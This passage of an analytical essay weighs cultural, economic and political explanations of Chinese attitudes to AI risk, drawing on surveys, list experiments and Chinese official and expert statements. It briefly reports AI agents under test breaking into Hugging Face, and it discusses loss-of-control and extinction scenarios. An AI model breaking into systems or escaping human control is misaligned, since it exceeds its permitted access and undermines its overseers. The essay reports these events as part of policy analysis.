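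Comparing companies with other institutions in China helps to separate the effects of culture from those of incentives. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a safety framework, and university researchers produce dozens of papers on frontier safety a month. These researchers went to the same schools as DeepSeek's engineers and read the same classics. But professors gain from publishing papers, while companies gain from having products on the market, and each group publishes roughly what one would expect given those incentives. Some of the difference may come from the people themselves, since researchers who care about safety may prefer to work at universities.

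The evidence is too thin to rank the causes within this explanation. The Index covers only three Chinese companies, and most of the pressures act on them at once. DeepSeek is short of chips, releases open models, trails the leaders and answers to a regulator that tests for political content, so we cannot infer from its F which of these matters most. Founders' fear of reprisal may add to their silence. Researchers would need to see how safety budgets changed when only one pressure changed. The American restriction on remote access to chips could be such a case, because it takes away computing power that developers rent abroad but does not change what the Cyberspace Administration asks of them.

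## What opinion surveys can show

China and the United States differ in their philosophical traditions, recent economic growth, political systems and news media. A survey of only these two countries therefore cannot show which difference makes people in China more positive about AI. Surveying more people in each country would not help, because the two groups would still differ in all these ways.

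Comparing China with countries that share only some of these features can help separate the explanations. Taiwan has Confucian traditions and Daoist temples, but also free elections and a free press. Indonesia's economy has grown quickly, but most of its people are Muslim. If people in Taiwan felt as positive about AI as people in China and Indonesians did not, the cultural explanation would look stronger. If Indonesians did and people in Taiwan did not, economic growth would look like the better explanation.

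### Predictions for seven countries

A fair test of the explanations needs a rule for each that someone could apply before seeing the results. The cultural explanation predicts positive attitudes where Confucianism, Daoism and East Asian Buddhism have had a strong influence. The growth version of the economic explanation predicts them where living standards have risen fast within living memory and are still rising. The political explanation predicts them where the government restricts its critics.

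Two large surveys provide most of the evidence. Gillespie and colleagues' survey covers Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Mexico. The AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, covers those four countries and Indonesia. Neither covers Taiwan or Vietnam. The comparisons between China and other countries in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), come mostly from these two surveys, so the report is not a separate test.

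| Country | Cultural prediction | Economic prediction | Political prediction | Survey results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Positive | Less positive | Less positive | About four in ten saw more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2022) |
| South Korea | Positive | Unclear: fast growth, now rich | Less positive | About six in ten (Ipsos, 2022) |
| Taiwan | Positive | Unclear: fast growth, now rich | Less positive | Not covered |
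| Singapore | Positive | Unclear: fast growth, now rich | Positive | More excited than nervous (Ipsos, 2025) |
| Vietnam | Positive | Positive | Positive | Not covered |
| Indonesia | Less positive | Positive | Less positive | Among the most excited (Ipsos, 2025) |
| Mexico | Less positive | Unclear: middle income, slow growth | Less positive | About two-thirds (Ipsos, 2022) |

For comparison, 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in the 2022 Ipsos survey.

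Indonesia is the clearest case against the explanation that Confucian culture makes people enthusiastic about AI. Stanford HAI reports that China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement about AI products in 2025, and that fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous. Indonesia has a Muslim majority, as does Malaysia, where respondents were similarly positive, so Confucianism is unlikely to explain Indonesians' enthusiasm.

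Japan is also a problem for the cultural explanation, because its respondents were closer to Americans than to the Chinese in 2022. But the Japanese have been among the least nervous in the Ipsos surveys, so someone who thinks East Asian traditions make people calm, rather than enthusiastic, could count Japan as support for the cultural explanation. South Korea fits that explanation better than Japan does. Its people were much more positive than Americans, even though the country is rich and its journalists can criticise the government.

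In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, attitudes to AI follow income more closely than heritage. In emerging economies, as classified by the International Monetary Fund, 57 percent of people trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. The most positive countries were consistently the emerging economies of India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, of which only China has a Confucian heritage. Censorship cannot explain the whole group either, because India and Nigeria hold competitive elections. Among the advanced economies, the researchers single out Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia as comparatively positive, but not Japan or South Korea.

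The economic explanation therefore fits the survey results best overall, though it does not account for South Korea or Norway. It is less clear why income matters. Nicole Gillespie says in Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* that AI probably offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits and opportunities. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the most excited countries tend to be those where people most expect AI to help the economy. But people who already like AI will probably expect it to help the economy, so this correlation does not show whether the excitement or the expectation came first.

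Trust in government may matter too. In Singapore, 81 percent of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76 percent in Indonesia and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Gillespie and colleagues also found that confidence in laws, safeguards and the organisations using AI had the strongest association with trust in AI. People who think regulators will protect them may be sincerely relaxed about AI, which would be a political cause of calm, but a different one from censorship.

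Seven countries, two of them without data, are too few to settle the question. Data from Vietnam would add little because all three explanations predict the same result there, whereas data from Taiwan would be far more useful.

### Online panels and different questions

Both surveys were conducted online, and in poorer countries people who answer online surveys tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian sample in Gillespie and colleagues' survey was disproportionately urban and educated. Controlling for age and education helps, but the samples still exclude people without internet access.

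Among the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, those in emerging economies used AI more, but Stanford HAI's data on whole populations show AI use rising with a country's income per person. The online samples in poorer countries therefore probably contain too many AI users. This distortion should be smaller in China than in Nigeria, since most Chinese adults are online.

The 2019 World Risk Poll is a useful check on online surveys because Gallup interviewed people by telephone or in person. Gallup asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next twenty years. Only about one in ten Chinese respondents expected mostly harm, compared with almost half in North America, so Chinese optimism is not just a product of online panels. But about half of Latin Americans also expected mostly harm, which makes Mexico's optimistic result in the Ipsos survey look less reliable.

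The wording of the question also changes the answer. The Chinese figure is 69 percent in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, but more than 85 percent in the Ipsos data that Zilan Qian's Asterisk essay cites from the Stanford report. Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent about one of four subjects, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. A Chinese respondent who said that the benefits outweigh the risks may have been thinking of software that helps doctors find tumours.

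The two surveys even found opposite trends. Ipsos found that people in many countries became more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI between 2022 and 2025, while Gillespie and colleagues found that they became less likely to do so between 2022 and 2024.

### Japanese robots and Shinto

People have long used religion to explain a supposed Japanese love of robots. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits called *kami* can inhabit natural things and sometimes man-made objects. The argument is that someone who grew up with this idea should not find a lifelike machine disturbing. The argument about Daoism and AI has the same form.

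Christoph Bartneck, who studies how people interact with robots, tested whether the Japanese had this attitude. With Tomohiro Suzuki, Takayuki Kanda and Tatsuya Nomura, he published *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007). They gave 467 people in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States fourteen questions measuring negative attitudes to interacting with robots, to robots' influence on society and to emotions in dealing with robots. About half came from universities and the rest from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

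The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. In an earlier, smaller study, Bartneck and colleagues also found that Japanese participants worried about robots' effect on society. They suggested that the Japanese might know more about robots' abilities and limits because they saw more robots in daily life and in the media.

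Fans of a robot dog are not a representative sample of any country, and the results do not rule out an influence from Shinto, since the Japanese might have been even more negative without it. But many writers had explained a Japanese love of robots without first checking how strong it was. In China, by contrast, several surveys have found that people are more positive about AI than Americans are.

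The American result is hard to reconcile with the view that Western fear of AI comes from *Frankenstein*. Americans were the most positive about robots in 2007 and are now among the most worried about AI, although they had the same novels and films then.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Few surveys in China have asked about extinction. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in the country. They recruited them through online forums open only to members of each university and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan (up to $2.80). They took several questions from American polls to compare the answers.

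Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. Only 17 percent agreed that it could threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. When the polling company YouGov put a similar question to Americans in 2023, 44 percent thought such a threat was very or somewhat likely. These results are the most direct evidence that at least some Chinese people are less worried about AI catastrophe than Americans.

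The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question, so the students' ranking is not proof of a distinctively Chinese calm about AI. The students were more worried than Americans about how AI might affect their daily lives. About half of them were only somewhat worried or not worried at all, while 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all.

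The students may have had a technical reason for being calm about extinction, since only half thought AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 67 percent of Americans thought this at least moderately likely. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to expect it to surpass humans.

Students at elite universities are not typical of the Chinese public, and Corvino and Li warn against generalising from them. Comparing them with students at Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would be fairer than comparing them with American adults. The American polls were also about a year older, and AI had advanced considerably in that time.

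Fear of the authorities could have affected the answers. The students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid, so they may have doubted that the survey was anonymous. Eighty-five percent wanted the government to regulate AI, which is also what the government wants. But when Corvino and Li asked the students which AI risks concerned them most, surveillance and loss of privacy came first. Complaining about surveillance is risky in a country where the state runs much of it, so this result suggests that many students answered frankly. Existential risk received the second-most first-place votes.

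### Seventy-one statements in Germany and China

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, compared the views of 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. The researchers wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from landing aeroplanes to destroying humanity. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky and how useful it would be for them, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

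The Chinese participants gave AI an average value of about +20 across all the statements, while the Germans gave it about −12. The Chinese also saw less risk and more benefit. But the two groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI.

Three of the statements concern AI catastrophe or something close to it.

| In ten years, AI … | How likely: China | How likely: Germany | How risky: China | How risky: Germany |
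|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 | +7 | +70 |
| considers humans as a threat | −23 | −41 | +6 | +41 |
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 | +14 | −21 |

The Chinese participants were much less worried than the Germans about loss of control, but they thought the destruction of humanity less unlikely and rated it as more of a risk. Someone could therefore argue that the Chinese are unworried by quoting only the first row, or argue the opposite by quoting only the last.

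Ratings of single statements in the survey by Brauner and colleagues are weak evidence. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so only about a dozen people in each country rated any one of them. The German participants, on average, put the destruction of humanity on the safe side of the scale, which suggests that some of them misread the question or answered it carelessly. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, and most of the participants had university degrees. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements and rely on the averages.

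More broadly, and contrary to the stereotype, the Chinese participants gave risks and benefits about equal weight when judging whether a development was good or bad, while the Germans gave benefits roughly twice the weight of risks. Indifference to risk therefore does not explain why the Chinese participants were more positive. They saw less risk and more benefit, but the researchers think other factors may also have contributed.

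Brauner and colleagues used country as a stand-in for culture, though they accept that culture is far more complex. They suggest that trust in the Chinese government might explain some of the difference. In one earlier study they describe, Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues found in 2022 that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not differ in how much they feared it. In another, from 2025, S. Wang compared 20 countries using standard measures of national culture, such as individualism, and found that age, sex and education explained most of the differences in attitudes. Wang's study is the closest anyone has come to testing the cultural explanation in its full sense. Its result goes against that explanation, but it covered attitudes to AI in general, not to catastrophe.

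### Enthusiasm or resignation

Qian objects in her Asterisk essay that people can give the same positive answer for opposite reasons. Suppose a pollster had asked Chinese parents in 2001 whether learning English was beneficial. Most would have said yes because they believed their children would need it, though many of the children never went on to use it. A parent who loved English and one who resented paying for the lessons would have given the same answer.

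Questions about trust are ambiguous too. A person who says she trusts AI may mean that it gives correct answers, or that it will bring opportunities she must not miss. Qian also points out that someone can think a change is good for the country but bad for himself. She quotes an economist who compared the closing of state factories in 1998 to major surgery that the patient needed to survive. A laid-off worker could agree with the economist and still be worse off for losing his job.

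Other survey results support her. In the student survey, 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems. These add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of the students held both views. Counting those students as enthusiasts because of their first answer would overlook their support for a pause.

Her objection is less damaging to the Ipsos survey, which has separate questions on whether AI products make people excited and whether they make them nervous. People who are merely resigned to AI have no obvious reason to say it excites them, and Chinese respondents were among the most excited in the survey. The fear of missing out is also not unique to China. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey of 47 countries, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI.

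A better survey would ask whether people would speed up, slow down or stop AI development if the choice were theirs, and separately whether they think it is wise to learn to use AI. Enthusiasts and people resigned to AI would both say it is wise to learn, but the enthusiasts would choose to speed up development and the resigned would choose to slow it down. To measure beliefs about catastrophe, the survey would also have to ask how likely people think it is that humans will lose control of AI, and whether they had heard of the idea before.

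### Counting hidden opinions

Better questions do not help if people are afraid to answer honestly. Social scientists call it preference falsification when people state views, in public or to a pollster, that they do not privately hold. Commentators who suspect that Chinese enthusiasm for AI is a performance are describing a form of preference falsification. A list experiment can measure it without asking anyone to admit to a particular opinion.

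Suppose researchers want to know how many people in China think the government lets AI companies move too fast. They divide 1,000 people at random into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking" and "I would like to live by the sea". The second group sees the same four and a fifth, "The government lets AI companies move too fast." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

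If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, because the groups are otherwise alike. This means about 30 percent of people agree with it. The researchers then ask a third group about the statement directly. If only 12 percent agree, roughly 18 percent of people are hiding their opinion.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each of the two list groups, the estimate of 30 percent would typically have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Halving the margin would require four times as many people. The method also fails to protect someone who agrees with all five statements, because her answer of "five" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them.

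*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, reports four list experiments on support for the political system, run in an online survey in China. The share of respondents who expressed support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when they were asked directly than when it was estimated from the lists. If people exaggerated the benefits of AI by as much, the Chinese figure of 69 percent would fall to about 44 percent, still above the American 35 percent. The real exaggeration is probably smaller, because criticising a chatbot is much safer than criticising the Party.

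No one appears to have published a list experiment on attitudes to AI catastrophe in China. Researchers would need at least two versions, because state newspapers print the claim that "AI may escape human control", while "the government lets AI companies move too fast" criticizes the government. If people hid only the second opinion, the political explanation would hold for criticism of the government but not for fear of AI.

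## How Chinese expert and official views have changed

Most surveys record attitudes at one moment, which makes it hard to separate an old cultural inheritance from a recent cause. Statements by Chinese scientists and officials over several years provide another test. If their views of AI catastrophe shifted within a few years, something that changed in those years must have caused the shift. A two-thousand-year-old heritage did not change in that time, so it might explain a lasting attitude but not the shift.

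The argument depends on views having really changed, and public statements are imperfect evidence that they did. It also covers only experts and officials, because nobody seems to have tracked year by year what the Chinese public thinks about extinction from AI.

### Early warnings

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues, whose history of China's AI safety institute draws on dozens of interviews. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. Andrew Yao began mentioning safety in public talks around 2020.

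*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes clearer signs of change in 2021. That year, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about an AGI that could keep improving itself until it far surpassed humans. The paper warned that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had already made similar claims, but Gao sat on high-level government advisory bodies and had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

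That September an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Party leaders had long said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan thinks they mostly meant that China should control its own technology. The committee's wording was closer to what AI safety researchers worry about, though the norms came from only one ministry and were not binding.

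Many outsiders saw no sign of Chinese concern about AI risk. Around 2023, a commenter on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers wrote that AI safety "isn't part of the Chinese gestalt", or roughly, the Chinese worldview. The commenter compared warning Chinese leaders about AI to a Saudi king phoning President Obama to ask him to ban American technology companies in case they accidentally killed God. In the commenter's view, Chinese advisers treated the subject as a formality required before Western academics would talk to them. Another commenter replied that Westerners' fear of extinction does not come from a cultural gap in which they care about their lives and Chinese people don't.

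The claim was already too sweeping, since Gao and Xue advised the government and had put their names to such concerns. It soon became harder to defend. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Sheehan credits it with bringing AI safety to wide attention in China. In May 2023, Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Yao and Xue co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning of human extinction and asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

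Officials followed within weeks. President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from October 2023, repeated the 2021 committee's call for human control almost word for word. In November a Chinese vice minister attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government had invited China despite considerable controversy. China signed the summit's declaration, which said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

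### The Third Plenum and a Chinese safety institute

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. At the same conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

Later that month the Party leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, and called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security, so Sheehan used the context to interpret it. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale dangers in mind. However, an official explanation of the document mentioned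 jobs, privacy and international norms, but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss.

Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that Chinese views of AI safety were changing quickly. He thought Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety. He also left open whether China signed the Bletchley Declaration out of genuine concern or as "geopolitical maneuvering".

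Fu Ying, Yao, Xue and Zeng wanted a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. They were what political scientists call policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea for years and wait for a chance to get it adopted. Several institutions in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. The government avoided choosing between them, and in February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at a summit in Paris as a network of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at its centre.

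The launch document asked for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. France and India had announced their own counterparts a month earlier, and neither had discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. A cultural explanation would lead us to expect France, rather than China, to raise such concerns.

However, Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association does not test models. Its website seemed to exist only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, an order reversed in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts involved are genuinely worried, but that the government supports them mainly because it wants a voice in international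 discussions.

In March 2025 the Chinese ambassador to Washington said AI could open "Pandora's box", an image from the same Greek myths as Prometheus. The next month the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

### Warnings in the Party's own journals

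The warnings became more frequent in 2026, and some of the most striking were in Chinese. In January, People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the world is watching superintelligence", a dialogue between Zeng Yi and the commentator Peng Fei. Zeng's interview about superintelligence, which China Daily published in English in February, resembles it. In April, Zeng and Xue spoke by video at Senator Bernie Sanders's event on AI risk on Capitol Hill. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the event in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). He wants the two governments to agree on indicators of how dangerous particular models are. In July, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

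Zeng had held such views for years, so his statements are better evidence that editors and officials gave him a platform than that anyone had changed their mind. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, is better evidence of a change. In mid-July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan, 2026), said that something people had long feared had happened. It retells Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is given the single goal of making paperclips and buries the Earth in them. It cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will escape control completely, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. It doesn't mention Confucius or Zhuangzi,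 and it concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

In mid-November *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post that collects Chinese statements. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. The warning may express the journal's own view rather than a new policy, and it does not call for slowing AI down.

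A few days later, on 19 November, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He had made the same appeal at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The wording has hardly changed since Xue's advisory committee published its norms in 2021, but China's president now uses it in talks with the US president.

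The trend has not been smooth. In June 2026 another Party journal, 红旗文稿, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, in which Yang Jianlei attributes panic about machines replacing humans to a failure to understand the technology. Yang argues that AI has no will of its own and remains a tool of production. Defenders of the cultural explanation could cite the article's calm tone, but its argument relies on Marx's account of history.

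### Western essays and their Chinese readers

In May 2026, AI Frontiers published Calvin Duff's analysis of mainland Chinese discussion of four Western essays that warn about AI and predict superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found | Share mentioning US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner | The US should keep its lead through a huge state project | 13 | Not reported |
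| "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Not reported |
| "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | The US and China could race to superintelligence | More than 20 | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, which people can defend against | More than 20 | 18% |

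Of the 61 main sources, 85 percent were neutral, taking no position on the claims in Amodei's essay, but they were often earnest. The day after the essay appeared, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, told its readers that humanity was about to gain unimaginable powers, which hung over it like a sword of Damocles. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he leads Anthropic and is one of the best-known supporters of American limits on chip sales to China. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat when the front of their car has already gone over a cliff.

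Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. They tended to soften or omit criticism of the Communist Party. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". AI Era shortened the timeline in "AI 2027" by removing everything about China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news service, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

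The original essays are freely available in mainland China, and some sources discuss the passages about China, so Duff thinks that writers and editors made most of these cuts without orders. Some may have been cautious, and others may have thought their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics.

Chinese editors mostly kept the frightening parts of warnings of catastrophe and cut the politics. If such warnings were culturally foreign, we would expect the editors to tone down those parts or present the warnings as a Western oddity. A later example fits the same pattern. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about AI as an alien kind of mind. Four days later, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) explained the essay at length, compared AI researchers to gardeners who can grow a model but cannot say how it works, and told readers that humans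 might well be losing control.

Readership is poor evidence of belief, though, and a neutral summary does not show what its author thinks, let alone its readers. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after it appeared because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well, so some of those readers were probably looking for investment ideas. Duff also started from articles that discuss the essays and did not count the editors who ignored them. He estimates that more than a million people read about the most popular essays, but that is a small share of China's population, and many of them probably work in technology. His study is strong evidence that Chinese readers can understand these warnings and take an interest in them, but it cannot show how many were persuaded.

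### What officials mean by "safety"

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Western researchers have been too quick to see agreement between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. In July 2025 he named Sheehan and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who believed the two were converging. He argued that the Chinese state's idea of safety puts the Party's political security first.

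His main evidence is standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. They require companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standards list 31 main risks, and those at the top are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

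Colville then asked some approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) named no programmes and responded that the government was working hard to protect all ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but added praise for official efforts. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed China's safety commitments in December 2024 also helped with the standards, so Colville concluded that they probably understood "safety" in the commitments in much the same way.

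A September 2026 essay by China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, supports Colville's view. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) reports that Chen saw AI as an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

Sheehan and Colville disagree less than they seem to, because they rely on different evidence. Colville examined what regulators make companies test, while Sheehan mostly examined what scientists and leaders say about future systems. A government can require 2,000 test questions about national unity and also worry that a future AI will escape control. Sheehan also warned that *anquan* is ambiguous and noted that the 2021 and 2022 rules dealt with content.

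Colville's objection means that a Chinese document about "AI safety" should count as evidence of concern about catastrophe only if it describes that danger. The 2025 standards would not count, but Gao's paper and the *Qiushi* article of November 2026, which appeared after Colville wrote, would. His objection gives little support to the cultural explanation, however, because the priorities he describes are those of a ruling party that wants to stay in power, and he does not trace them to the classics.

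### Could culture still set the starting point?

A defender of the cultural explanation can accept this whole chronology and still argue that culture sets how worried people are to begin with, while events raise or lower that level. If heritage made Chinese officials 20 points less worried than American ones on some scale, an alarming accident could raise worry by 30 points in both countries and leave the gap unchanged. Rapid change refutes the claim that an old inheritance fixes Chinese attitudes, but not the more modest claim that it produces a gap between the two countries.

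The modest claim also has a problem, because the gap between the two governments has changed. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI. At the Paris summit where the Chinese association appeared, Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control. The next day, Trump said the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". An election explains the American reversal well enough without appealing to ancient philosophy, and we should look for equally recent causes in China.

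A simpler explanation for the late start is that the ideas had to reach China from abroad. Singer and colleagues describe them spreading through joint statements, summits and scientific collaborations, and Yao had spent thirty years at American universities before he returned in 2004. The late arrival of an idea does not show that a culture resisted it. Defenders of the cultural explanation may say that this history proves the worry is foreign, but most people in France or Canada also learned of it from a few researchers elsewhere.

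Fears that AI will displace workers have risen just as fast. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that they shot up in China within two years, among ordinary people and apparently among senior officials. The Party is now also concerned about the public's anxiety. Fear of job loss is separate from fear of extinction, but it too has changed much faster than traditions do.

Culture may have more influence on how people argue. Xinhua's commentary on Xi's speech in Shanghai, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), quotes an old maxim about strategy coming before success and says AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. Few American officials would put it that way. Other differences of style have practical causes. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly through robots that learn from the physical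 world, while Americans imagine software that suddenly improves itself. She connects this difference to each country's resources, since China is short of advanced chips but good at making robots. Someone who expects slow progress will probably also expect more time to correct mistakes.

People can also use the same heritage to explain alarm. A reader commenting on the forum post *Xi Jinping's readout after an AI "study session"*, about the Politburo meeting of April 2025, argues that Confucian thought and imperial tradition make Chinese rulers want control, so it is reasonable for them to oppose anything that might doom their country. Writers have now used Confucianism to explain both calm and worry about AI, much as they used it to explain both reluctance and enthusiasm about technology.

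### Diplomatic uses of alarm

Sceptics argue that only the words have changed. Chinese officials have good reasons to talk about AI risk whether or not they believe in it. Signing the Bletchley declaration kept China in international discussions without placing new requirements on it. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, gives it a leading role in setting rules and helps it seek support from developing countries. Calling for human control of AI also makes China look responsible while an American president resists regulation, and it requires little of China.

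Some of the texts serve these purposes openly. After retelling the paperclip story, the July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and it ends by opposing the overuse of "national security", a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. In September the state newspaper Global Times published Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which argues that Washington should stop competing so hard because no winner of an AI race could escape the risks.

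The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also each suit the side that gave them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention military decisions. After the September summit, the White House announced that both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither the shared term nor the statement about human control commits either side to much.

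Official hostility can also have diplomatic causes. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) examine China's response to American AI companies' calls for a slowdown. When OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in June and July 2026 that safety might require one, some Chinese media covered them and the government did not react. It objected only in September, after an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei combined the proposal with a call for tighter chip controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. The foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Almost all of the criticism was about how he had described China. Sheehan and Zhuang expected this, since the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers a technical proposal.

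Outside the government they found mostly scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, much as in the United States. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing down as one response. These members had less reason to speak for diplomatic effect in private, although they were still talking to researchers from an American think tank.

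Statements to a Chinese audience are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. The 2021 norms, the Third Plenum document and the articles in *Qiushi* showed Chinese officials and scholars which concerns about AI the Party considered legitimate. Foreigners read these texts too, but a government that wanted only to impress them would not have needed to publish its warnings in Chinese.

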